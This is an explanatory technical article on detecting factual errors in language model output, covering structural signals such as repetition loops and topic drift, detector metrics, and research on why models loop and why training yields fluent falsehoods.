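# Structural signals and source checks for detecting factual errors in language model text

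## Factual errors, structural signals and how detectors are scored

A large language model writes text by predicting one word, or fragment of a word, after another. Its answers usually read well but sometimes contain false statements, which researchers commonly call hallucinations. Comparing an answer with an outside source can catch these statements, but it takes time and depends on finding the right source. A quicker approach is to look for warning signs in the answer's form, such as repetition or a change of subject, but this helps only to the extent that false statements come with such signs.

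Suppose a model, asked for a short biography of an astronomer, returns this:

> Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin was born in Wendover, England, on 10 May 1903. She showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. She showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. She showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. Wendover lies at the edge of the Chiltern Hills, which are popular with walkers.

A program could notice two of the biography's faults without looking anything up. It can find the repetition by comparing each sentence with the one before. The turn towards walking country is harder to detect, but a program can measure how little the last sentence has to do with the question. Neither check would catch the wrong birth year, because that sentence differs from the correct one (she was born in 1900) by only one digit. The repetitive and off-topic sentences are both true, so deleting them would not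 remove the factual error.

### Kinds of error

A factual error is a statement that is false about the world, whatever the prompt or any supplied document says. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

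An unfaithful answer makes claims that its source document does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the agency approved it in 2019. An incoherent answer gets stuck repeating itself, strays from its subject or contradicts itself.

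Each fault can occur without the others. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but false. An answer that repeats "Canberra is the capital of Australia" forty times is incoherent but true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary that is unfaithful but true. A BBC article described the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and a system's summary correctly added "2016". Annotators judged one-sentence summaries of 500 articles from each of four systems. For the best system, 73.1% of summaries contained something the article did not support, and all three annotators agreed that 7.8% were unfaithful but true. In those systems, which are now old, unfaithful summaries were usually also false.

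The difference between faithfulness and truth affects what a detector's score means. Maynez and colleagues also ran an entailment check, in which a classifier estimates whether one text supports another, on the articles and their summaries. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness but only 0.26 with their judgements of truth.

The term "hallucination" is used inconsistently for these faults. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how its meaning widened from text with no basis in the input to fluent but false text in general. *HAD* (2025), which sorts hallucinations into eleven fine-grained categories, places internal inconsistency under faithfulness, along with failures to follow instructions. A published "hallucination detection" rate may therefore refer to any of these faults, and readers have to check which one the annotators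 marked.

### Where a signal can come from

Structural signals come from the text alone, such as repeated phrases, sentence lengths and the distance between one paragraph's subject and the next. Anyone who has the question and the answer can compute them. Other signals come from the model's internal state, the numbers its layers compute while it writes, including the probability it gave to each word. Reading them requires access to the model, and Marín (2026) points out in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that companies that rent a model over the internet generally don't have it. The only other source is outside evidence, such as a reference work, a database or a calculator. Asking the model the same question several times yields only more text, though people do it to learn something about the model's internal uncertainty.

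Authors use "internal" to describe both the text and the model. In *HAD*, "internal inconsistency" means a fault in the text, such as two sentences that conflict. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), "internal" refers to the network's layers. Neither kind of signal requires a source, but they have little else in common, and evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

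### The same-structure argument

The answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same number of words, the same grammar and the same topic, and neither repeats itself. A program that works only from those properties must give the correct answer and the incorrect one the same score.

Let φ(x) be the list of structural properties measured on a text x, and let the detector's score be s(x) = g(φ(x)), where g is any rule for combining those properties. Suppose answer a is correct, answer b contains a factual error, and φ(a) = φ(b). Then s(a) = s(b) for every g, so any threshold flags both answers or neither, and the detector gets exactly one of them wrong. More training data for g cannot help, because g receives the same input for both answers.

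A property added to φ could reliably favour the true answer only if it carried information about Australia. Letter count, for example, would separate "Sydney" (six letters) from "Canberra" (eight), but a preference for longer city names would fail on other countries. A detector that used information about Australia would contain a store of facts, and its success would be evidence that the stored facts help detect errors, rather than that structure does.

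Contradiction is a partial exception. If a biography gives 1900 as the birth year in one sentence and 1903 in another, a program can establish without a source that at least one sentence is false, but not which. An answer that gives 1903 throughout passes this check even if 1903 is wrong.

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for *ReFACT* from well-rated answers on a Reddit science forum. They had a model negate a statement or swap a term, so that an answer about copying errors in "your DNA" became one about "your RNA". Annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, relevant and contrary to scientific consensus. In a batch of 400 attempts, between 57% and 58% passed, and the finished set has 1,001 items. Fluent falsehoods are evidently easy to make. The set can't be used to estimate how often models produce them unprompted, because the annotators discarded incoherent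 answers.

The argument rules out a guaranteed link between structural faults and false statements, but the two may still be correlated. For example, a model that lacks information on a subject might also ramble more, in which case rambling would be a useful warning. A fault's value as a warning depends on how often it accompanies false statements compared with true ones. If loops accompanied 30% of false statements and 5% of true ones, a loop would be good grounds for suspicion, even though a loop detector would miss most errors. If both rates were 5%, a loop would not be evidence of falsehood. The actual rates have to be measured.

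### Why training produces fluent falsehoods

There is a theoretical reason to expect many false statements in good prose. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout that text, and the model can apply them to new sentences. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn from thousands of examples what a sentence about a birthday looks like and still have no basis for choosing the day. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by Kalai and others, compares this to labelling photographs of pets by the pet's birthday instead of by species.

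Kalai and colleagues make the point exact by relating writing to classification. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Build a test in which half the items come from the training distribution, assumed to be free of errors, and half are random draws from E. Then use the model as the classifier: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise reject it. If err_iiv is the share of items that this "is it valid" test gets wrong, and err is the probability that the model writes an error, then

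err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

The bound follows from the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts only texts that the model writes with probability above 1/|E|, so each error it wrongly accepts adds directly to err. Valid texts that it wrongly rejects add to err indirectly. The model gives rejected texts the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. The valid texts among them can hold at most |V|/|E| in total, and the rest of the probability is on errors.

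A classifier cannot identify a person's birthday when the date is missing from the training text, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, which keeps |V|/|E| small. A companion theorem shows that the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that models rarely err on country capitals, which appear many times. Answering Sydney instead of Canberra therefore illustrates the logic clearly but is probably not a typical mistake.

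Later training removes some of these errors, but common tests hinder this by giving zero for both a wrong answer and an "I don't know". OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

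The main analysis considers only plausible texts, on the grounds that leading models rarely write nonsense. It gives a reason to expect errors without visible faults but does not estimate their share. Its definition of truth is also limited in places. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the 2024 framework of Kalai and Vempala, from which the work grew, a fact is any statement that the distribution of documents can produce. The 2025 version assumes that everything in the training text is valid. Real training text contains falsehoods, and a model can reproduce them as fluently as true statements.

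### Embeddings

Programs use embeddings to detect that "the doctor was late" and "the physician had not arrived" concern the same thing, which counting words will not reveal. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the models that produce embeddings are called encoders. The encoders Marín used produce lists of 384 or 768 numbers. Developers often train encoders on pairs of related texts so that the embeddings of related texts lie close together and those of unrelated texts lie far apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as directions in space. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

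This makes embeddings good at detecting a change of subject. But training places texts close together when people use them in similar ways, and people can use true and false answers to a question in very similar ways. Marín argues that "Sydney" and "Canberra" have nearby embeddings for this reason. In preliminary work, Wang and colleagues similarly found that measures such as BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, gave scores above 0.85 to answers that reversed the facts. Still, nearby embeddings are not identical, so the same-structure argument applies to them only approximately. Marín calls the claim a working hypothesis without a general proof, and it needs to be tested in experiments on embedding-based detectors.

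### Counting a detector's mistakes

Take 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and a detector that flags 150. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| True statements | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are false (60 of 150, or 40%, in this example). Recall is the share of false statements that the detector flags (60 of 100, or 60%). The false-alarm rate is the share of true statements that it flags (90 of 900, or 10%). Most of the flags are wrong even at a 10% false-alarm rate because true statements far outnumber false ones, so precision depends on how common errors are. Accuracy is 87% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90%. Wang and colleagues therefore report accuracy alongside F1, the harmonic mean of precision and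 recall, which is 0.48 in this example.

All of these figures depend on the threshold for flagging an answer. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, which is chance. Below 0.5, true answers tend to get higher suspicion scores than false ones. A high AUROC does not determine where to set the threshold or what precision to expect there.

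The result also depends on whether the detector is scored on whole answers or on individual sentences. Kalai and colleagues treat a biography with one or more falsehoods as a single error. By that standard, a loop detector that flags the Payne-Gaposchkin biography has correctly caught a false answer, even though it flagged only true statements and missed the wrong date. Scoring each sentence would count those flags and the missed date as detector errors.

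## Detecting loops and judging what they say about truth

Loops are the easiest structural signal to measure, since a program needs only the text and a limit on repetition. Judging what a loop implies about truth is harder, because models can start looping for reasons that have little to do with whether their sentences are true.

### Counting repeated phrases

The usual method slides a window of fixed length along the text, counts how often each sequence of words appears, and flags the text if any sequence reaches a chosen count. With a window of four words and a count of three, it would flag the Payne-Gaposchkin biography, because the repeated sentence, "She showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen", contains five four-word sequences that each appear three times.

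Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, used a much stricter rule. They studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and flagged a response if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared at least 20 times. If a loop repeats a unit of L tokens, a rule with window n and count k flags it after

k − 1 + ⌈n/L⌉ copies,

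where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and overlapping occurrences count. An eight-token sentence has to appear 23 times in a row before this rule flags it, so the biography passes.

The rule's strictness prevents false alarms. The table gives the share of responses to mathematics problems that each of four versions of the rule flagged. The models used greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at every step.

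| Model | 10 tokens, 10 times | 10 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 20 times | 30 tokens, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 47% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 59% | 30% | 27% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

The researchers read responses that the loosest rule flagged and their own rule did not. Nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the expression (33/(2√14))y. QwQ-32B loops in 49% of responses by one rule and 4% by another, so a looping rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

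A strict rule also misses long cycles. The models could write at most 30,000 tokens per response, so a block of more than 1,500 tokens could never appear the required 20 times. Pipis and colleagues lowered the count to 10 for models that don't write out long reasoning, whose responses are shorter.

### Loops that exact matching misses

Suppose the biography had read: "She showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. Hydrogen, she found, makes up most of a star. Stars, according to her work, are largely hydrogen." This version conveys no more information than the original, but no four-word sequence appears twice.

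Reasoning models produce loops like this. Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker3-1.5B a problem about pairing up twelve letters and writing each pair in alphabetical order. For paragraphs, the model restated in slightly different words that each pair goes in alphabetical order. Later it began repeating one sentence about this verbatim and never stopped.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular Reasoning* that reworded repetition consistently comes before verbatim repetition. They averaged the model's internal activations over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 groups by the similarity of these averages, and tracked the order in which the model moved between groups. The order began to cycle while the wording was still changing. Someone without access to the model could try the same method with sentence embeddings, though this would probably also flag reasoning that returns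 to an earlier step for good reason.

Loops can also be hard to detect in lists. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When the smallest model, E2B, tried to name the 88 constellations, its first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". The numbering changes on every line, so no long sequence repeats exactly. Their detector therefore ignores list markers, capitalization and spacing, and flags four or more consecutive lines that are otherwise identical. It also flags any unit of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats at least three times at the end of an output.

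Human reviewers checked this detector on 81 outputs without seeing its verdicts. Its precision was 87.8% and its recall 81.8%. The eight loops it missed were long blocks that exceeded 40 tokens or varied too much between copies. The researchers had deliberately included many looping outputs, so precision in ordinary use could be quite different.

Four of the five false alarms came from lines of checking that were left empty when the program removed their markers. The detector made a similar error on good answers from the largest model, 31B. Before listing the constellations, this model often went through the alphabet, ending with "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)". In one set of 48 outputs, the detector flagged eight that went on to list all 88 constellations and stop normally.

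### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens more, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

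All nine models looped at low temperature, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Among the Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of greedy responses, the 7-billion version in 49% and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, but its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the researchers concluded that errors in learning are a key cause. Smaller models also looped more than larger ones, and students more than their teachers, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions.

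Most models also looped more on harder problems. In each 15-problem paper, the researchers counted the five problems a model solved most often at temperature 0.8 as easy and the five it solved least often as hard. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 reasoning models, however, looped more on the easy problems.

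Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems drawn from tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Looping rates ranged from 62% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to under 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have different rates.

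They found no significant relation between looping and model size, but their results partly agree with those of Pipis and colleagues. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the looping rate on LoopBench falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as size rises from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. The rate doesn't fall steadily in the newer Qwen3 models, where it is 29%, 27% and 31% at 8, 14 and 32 billion. Size seems to affect looping within some families, but it does not predict looping across models with different training.

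### How loops start

Pipis and colleagues show how a student can loop after learning from a teacher that doesn't. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and repeats a known fact 30% of the time. Repeating a fact is easy to learn because it works the same way in every problem. The useful step is one of five, all equally common across problems, and the student cannot tell which one a given problem needs.

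The student therefore has to use the same probabilities everywhere. Call its probability for repeating q₀ and its probabilities for the five useful steps q₁ to q₅. Training maximises the average log-probability of the teacher's choices:

0.3 log q₀ + 0.14 log q₁ + … + 0.14 log q₅.

The 0.14 is 0.7 divided by five, since each useful step is the right one in a fifth of the problems. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the expression is largest when each equals the number in front of its logarithm, so the student gives the repeating step 0.3 and each useful step 0.14. With greedy decoding, the teacher would move on, since it does so with probability 0.7, but the student repeats because 0.3 is its highest probability. Its next choice is nearly the same, so it repeats again.

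Proposition 3.1 of the paper extends this result to any number n of useful steps. If the teacher repeats with probability p, the student assigns each useful step a probability of (1 − p)/n and gets stuck whenever p is larger. When p is 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough for the student to get stuck.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small models to find their way through a graph with five branches, one of which led to the goal. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the right branch was hard to learn and returning was easy. With greedy decoding the trained model kept going back to the start, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. (These figures come from models that the researchers retrained after correcting an error in their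 first version.)

Loops can also arise when every step is easy to learn. In a second version of the task, the training examples chose a branch at random, followed it to the end, and started again if it was the wrong one. A model that had learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by a few hundredths, but it made the same errors each time it returned to the start, and its most likely branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely branch, so the model kept re-entering the same wrong one and solved only 44% of cases. At every higher temperature tested, it solved about 99%.

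Copying what it has just written can't fully explain why a model prefers the same branch again. Its second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selects the second choice. When the researchers changed the training examples to favour branches not yet visited, greedy loops disappeared.

Other researchers trace loops to repetition in the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found that models of similar size trained on the same text could still differ in whether they ended up repeating one token endlessly. However, this test gave the models no prompt and only two tokens of context.

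### Why loops persist

Once a model has repeated itself, it becomes more likely to do so again. Pipis and colleagues showed this in the graph task by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. This was too rare to change how the model began, but once it had repeated itself a few times, the probability of another repetition rose towards 1. Duan and colleagues found that a reasoning model's uncertainty about its next token fell almost to zero when a loop began. A high probability on a repeated sentence may therefore reflect only the repetition, which is a problem for detectors that treat the model's probabilities as a sign of truth.

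Common sampling settings can then make the loop impossible to escape. Top-p sampling selects tokens from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.9, and the model draws only from those. Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that, with a limit of 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only candidate. If every token of a repeated sentence is that probable, the loop is locked and will continue until the model reaches its length limit.

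For example, suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and gives each next token in the repeat a probability of 0.99. The chance of 20 more copies is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, without top-p sampling and 100% with top-p at 0.9.

Chen and Wang gave eleven open models sentences and short structured passages repeated up to 200 times, and recorded the probability of every token. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages, depending on the model, stayed locked through the last ten repetitions. Without a top-p cut-off, none did. But a loop can last a long time without being locked. When Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and lists, 360 times each at a temperature of 0.6 with no cut-off, the models looped until they reached the length limit 53 and 40 times, compared with 59 and 54 times under the models' recommended settings.

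### Repetition penalties and their side effects

A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. If the penalty has a fixed maximum, the repeated token's rising probability can overcome it. Chen and Wang calculate that, with top-p at 0.9, subtracting 2 from a token's score raises the probability at which it locks (becomes the only token that can be sampled) from 0.9 to 0.985, and many loops exceed that. A penalty that keeps growing with each copy eventually makes it possible to leave the loop, provided that unused tokens keep some probability.

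DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a widely used repetition penalty, grows exponentially with the length of the matching passage. To protect formatting, it doesn't match across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks. These are common in structured output, which keeps matches short and the penalty small. In free generation with six models, 199 loops occurred despite DRY, and none had more than seven tokens between these separators.

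Penalties also suppress repetition that an answer needs. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, where a solution has to reuse its expressions. When a user asked for verbatim repetition, the completion rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. On 24 tasks with reference answers, F1 scores fell from 31.3% under the recommended settings to about 18.6% with DRY for one model, and from 31.5% to about 24.8% for the other. Replacing DRY's rule with one that counts how often the same continuation has occurred restored accuracy on the mathematics problems, and only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until the length limit.

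Lazaridis and colleagues found that a simpler penalty directly caused errors when they asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long program in Rust. At a setting of 1.30, at least 20 of 30 programs contained corrupted code, including an invented command, `writable!`, in place of Rust's `writeln!`. Because the model had already used `writeln!`, the penalty made it less likely than the invented command. A setting of 1.15 caused no such damage, and the 31B model was unaffected even at 1.30. The penalty could in principle also distort names and dates that a factual answer has to repeat, though the Rust test doesn't measure that.

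### From looping to factual error

The AIME results link looping to harder math problems. But they compare easy problems with hard ones, so they don't show whether looping answers to the same problem are wrong more often than answers that don't loop. A response that loops until it runs out of space may also fail without stating anything false, because it never gives an answer.

Treating loops as evidence of error would cast doubt on many correct answers from the Phi-4 models. Pipis and colleagues read the responses and found that the models often solved the problem, presented the answer, and then got stuck repeating lines like "We'll produce answer in plain text." This happened more on easy problems because the models solved those more often.

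Two loops by OpenThinker3-1.5B show that repeated text can be true or false. In the letter-pairing problem, the model repeated that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, which is true. In another problem, it had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into numbers divisible by 22. It correctly found that the four digits in even positions must sum to 18, but then fixed the last of those digits and wrongly required the other three to sum to 18 as well. This led to a contradiction, and the model started again and made the same mistake several times. A loop detector would treat both cases alike. Some correct answers also have to repeat. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, and with enough digits written out it would meet any rule that detects loops by counting repetitions.

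The absence of loops is also weak evidence of truth. When QwQ-32B took over the letter-pairing problem just before the final loop, it produced two different continuations in five attempts. Neither looped, but one missed a case and got the wrong total.

Raising the temperature can turn looping failures into failures that don't loop. In the example with five useful steps, a student at temperature 1 repeats itself 30% of the time, takes the right step 14% of the time and takes a wrong one 56% of the time, so it usually escapes the loop by making a mistake. In the first graph task, higher temperatures also greatly reduced looping but raised accuracy only to about chance. In the second, where the errors in learning were small, a higher temperature fixed nearly all the failures. The disappearance of loops therefore doesn't show whether the failures were fixed or only stopped looping.

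This evidence comes mostly from mathematics and artificial tasks. The lists that Lazaridis and colleagues requested are the closest it comes to factual questions. Their detector flagged 51 of 512 outputs from the unedited models, and all 51 came from three of the eight prompts, which asked for the constellations, the episodes of the television series *Firefly* and the episodes of *The Wire*. It flagged no lists of US presidents, EU member states or noble gases. When the researchers allowed longer outputs, the larger models sometimes generated thousands of tokens trying to correct a single episode title. These results are consistent with loops arising where a model lacks the facts, although the researchers caution that they did not establish the cause.

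Even there, the error may have begun before the repetition. Virgo is 86th in the alphabetical list of constellations, but E2B reached it at number 47, so it had already left out at least 39 names. That left 41 numbers to fill and only two more constellations to list, Volans and Vulpecula. The loop detector correctly flagged the list, but most of the omissions came before the repetition started.

Lazaridis and colleagues also altered small parts of the models to suppress loops, a rough test of whether fewer loops mean better answers. Suppressing loops evidently did not supply the facts missing from the answers. On new prompts and random seeds, E4B's loops fell from 18 to 2 in 96 outputs, while the share of required list items it supplied rose only from 88.2% to 89.3%. E2B's loops fell from 6 to 1, but its share of items supplied fell from 79.5% to 69.5%. These averages include prompts that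 never caused loops, and they measure missing items rather than false statements.

The most useful figure would compare the accuracy of looping and non-looping answers to the same factual questions. The main results of Pipis and colleagues, Lazaridis and colleagues, and Chen and Wang do not include this comparison, so they can't show how much more often loops accompany false answers than true ones.

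A loop detector cannot catch more false answers than there are looping answers, so its recall is at most the share of answers that loop divided by the share that are false. Duan and colleagues tested twelve configurations of commercial models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many subjects, and none looped on more than 1% of them. If such a model got 20% of its answers wrong, a loop detector would find at most one in twenty of the false answers. Its precision could still be high, because nearly all of the few looping answers might be false, but someone would have to check whether they were.

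## Measuring topic drift in long answers

A long answer can also drift from its subject, as the Payne-Gaposchkin biography does when it turns to walking in the Chilterns. But researchers also use "drift" for an answer that starts with true claims and then makes false ones, and measuring this kind of drift requires knowing which claims are true.

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) defines semantic drift as text moving away from the prompt's subject and losing relevance, coherence or truthfulness, but its drift score depends on the order of correct and incorrect claims. *When Less is More* (2026) uses the same term for fluent paraphrases that stay on topic but change the meaning. For example, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny." The two sentences share a topic and most of their words, so a measure of topic would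 show almost no drift.

### Scoring the order of true and false claims

To compute the drift score, someone first has to split the answer into atomic claims and label each one 1 if a source supports it and 0 if not. For an answer with N claims, the score considers every point k at which the answer could be cut in two:

D(k) = ½ × (share of the first k claims labelled 1 + share of the other N − k claims labelled 0).

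The drift score is the largest D(k), and the k that produces it is the drift point. Requiring a minimum number of claims on each side stops one or two claims from deciding the result.

Take ten claims with the labels 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0, and require at least two claims per side.

| Cut after claim | Share of 1s before | Share of 0s after | D(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/2 | 6/8 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 0.69 |
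| 4 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4/6 | 4/4 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 4/7 | 3/3 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 4/8 | 2/2 | 0.75 |

The best cut comes after five claims, so the drift score is 0.90. A score of 1 means that every true claim came before every false one. An answer that is entirely true or entirely false scores 0.5 wherever the cut falls.

An answer with no trend usually scores above 0.5, because the score uses the best cut, chosen using the labels themselves, and almost any sequence has some cut that makes it look ordered. For example, the alternating labels 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 score 0.62 with a cut after the third claim, since two of the three labels before the cut are 1s and four of the seven after it are 0s.

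A permutation test corrects for this by shuffling the labels many times and counting how often the shuffled labels score at least as high as the original ones. The ten-claim example is small enough to work out exactly. There are 210 ways to order four 1s and six 0s, and ten of them score 0.90 or more, so chance would produce a score that high about 5% of the time.

### Drift in Llama 2's biographies

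Spataru and colleagues had Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, write Wikipedia-style biographies of 500 people. Another model split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The mean drift score was 0.78, or 0.80 when excluding biographies that were entirely right or entirely wrong.

More than 40% of the biographies scored at least 0.75, and the researchers shuffled the labels of each of these 1,000 times. The average share of shuffles that scored as high was under 0.02 according to the main text, but under 0.02%, a hundred times lower, according to an appendix. Either figure makes chance an unlikely explanation for the high scores.

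The drift point separated true claims from false ones only partly, since 82% of claims before it had support and 34% of claims after it still did. It often came early, falling within the first tenth of the claims in 37% of biographies, which is only four or five claims in a biography of average length. Many of these biographies therefore got a few basic facts right and then became unreliable.

The drift score is also a poor indicator of a model's overall accuracy. About 25% of the claims made by Falcon-7B, an older open model, were supported, compared with 54% of GPT-4's, yet their mean drift scores were 0.77 and 0.78.

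When the researchers read high-scoring biographies, they found three kinds of drift:

- **Repetition.** The model correctly called Queen Suthida of Thailand a former flight attendant, then continued in the same sentence form with false claims that she was a former actress, model and Miss Universe.
- **Invention.** A biography of Steve Cummins began with one correct fact and made up the rest of his career.
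- **Plausible additions.** A long and mostly accurate biography of the actor Matthew Perry ended by sending him to the University of Southern California, where he had only intended to enrol, and making him a member of a fraternity there.

In all three examples, the false claims are about the right person. A program that measured only distance from the subject would be unlikely to flag them.

The labels can also mix the two meanings of drift. In one of the paper's examples, a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea adds that Mariah Carey is a singer. This claim is true but irrelevant, and it gets the label "False". An answer that moved on to true statements about another subject could therefore get a high drift score without containing a factual error.

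### Stopping before the errors

If false claims tend to come late, ending an answer early should remove more false claims than true ones. The best place to stop would be the drift point, but finding it requires the truth labels, so Spataru and colleagues looked for a signal available while the model writes.

In a test on 4,516 sentences from biographies written by a model, measures based on the model's token probabilities had little correlation with accuracy, and averaging them over five samples didn't help. Comparing each sentence with other biographies the model wrote of the same person worked better. The less a sentence resembled anything in those biographies, the less accurate it tended to be, with a correlation of −0.41.

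They turned this into a stopping rule. Each sentence gets an inconsistency score, and the biography ends just before the first sentence that scores more than 50% above the opening sentence. Another rule, which needs less computation, ends the biography as soon as the end-of-text token is among the model's five most probable next tokens. The table compares the rules by average number of claims per biography, with the supported and unsupported counts calculated from the reported percentages.

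| Rule | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 43.9 | 19.6 | 24.3 | 44.6% |
| Stop at the true drift point | 10.0 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 81.7% |
| Stop when an ending is probable | 14.5 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 58.0% |
| Stop when samples disagree | 13.4 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 67.6% |
| Pick the most consistent of five versions of each sentence, and stop when samples disagree | 17.1 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 67.2% |

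Stopping when samples disagreed removed 82% of the unsupported claims but kept only 46% of the supported ones. It also took roughly ten times as much computation as the other rule. The comparison has no baseline that cuts every biography at the same length, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from detection rather than from shorter text.

The gains were less clear outside biographies. When Llama 2 wrote about 5,000 Wikipedia topics, stopping on disagreement lowered one measure of overlap with the facts in the real article from 19.5 to 19.1, but raised a measure based on questions and answers from 30.9 to 33.1.

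The researchers also let the model question a second system that could look up answers. With one question per biography, the share of supported claims was 43.9%, slightly below the 44.6% without help. With unlimited questions it rose to 54.4%, but the biographies were less than half as long and 54 of the 500 contained no claims. The model asked many unnecessary questions and handled wrong answers poorly. After finishing a biography, it sometimes went off topic and began a false paragraph about how it had made its queries.

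### Error position in newer models

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, makes far fewer errors in biographies than Llama 2, but its errors still become more common as its answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia or web search results fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

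Some of this small decline could come from how the claims were checked. The program counted a claim as an error if it found no support, and support is harder to find for obscure details, which are probably more common in longer answers. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 89% of a sample of 786 claims.

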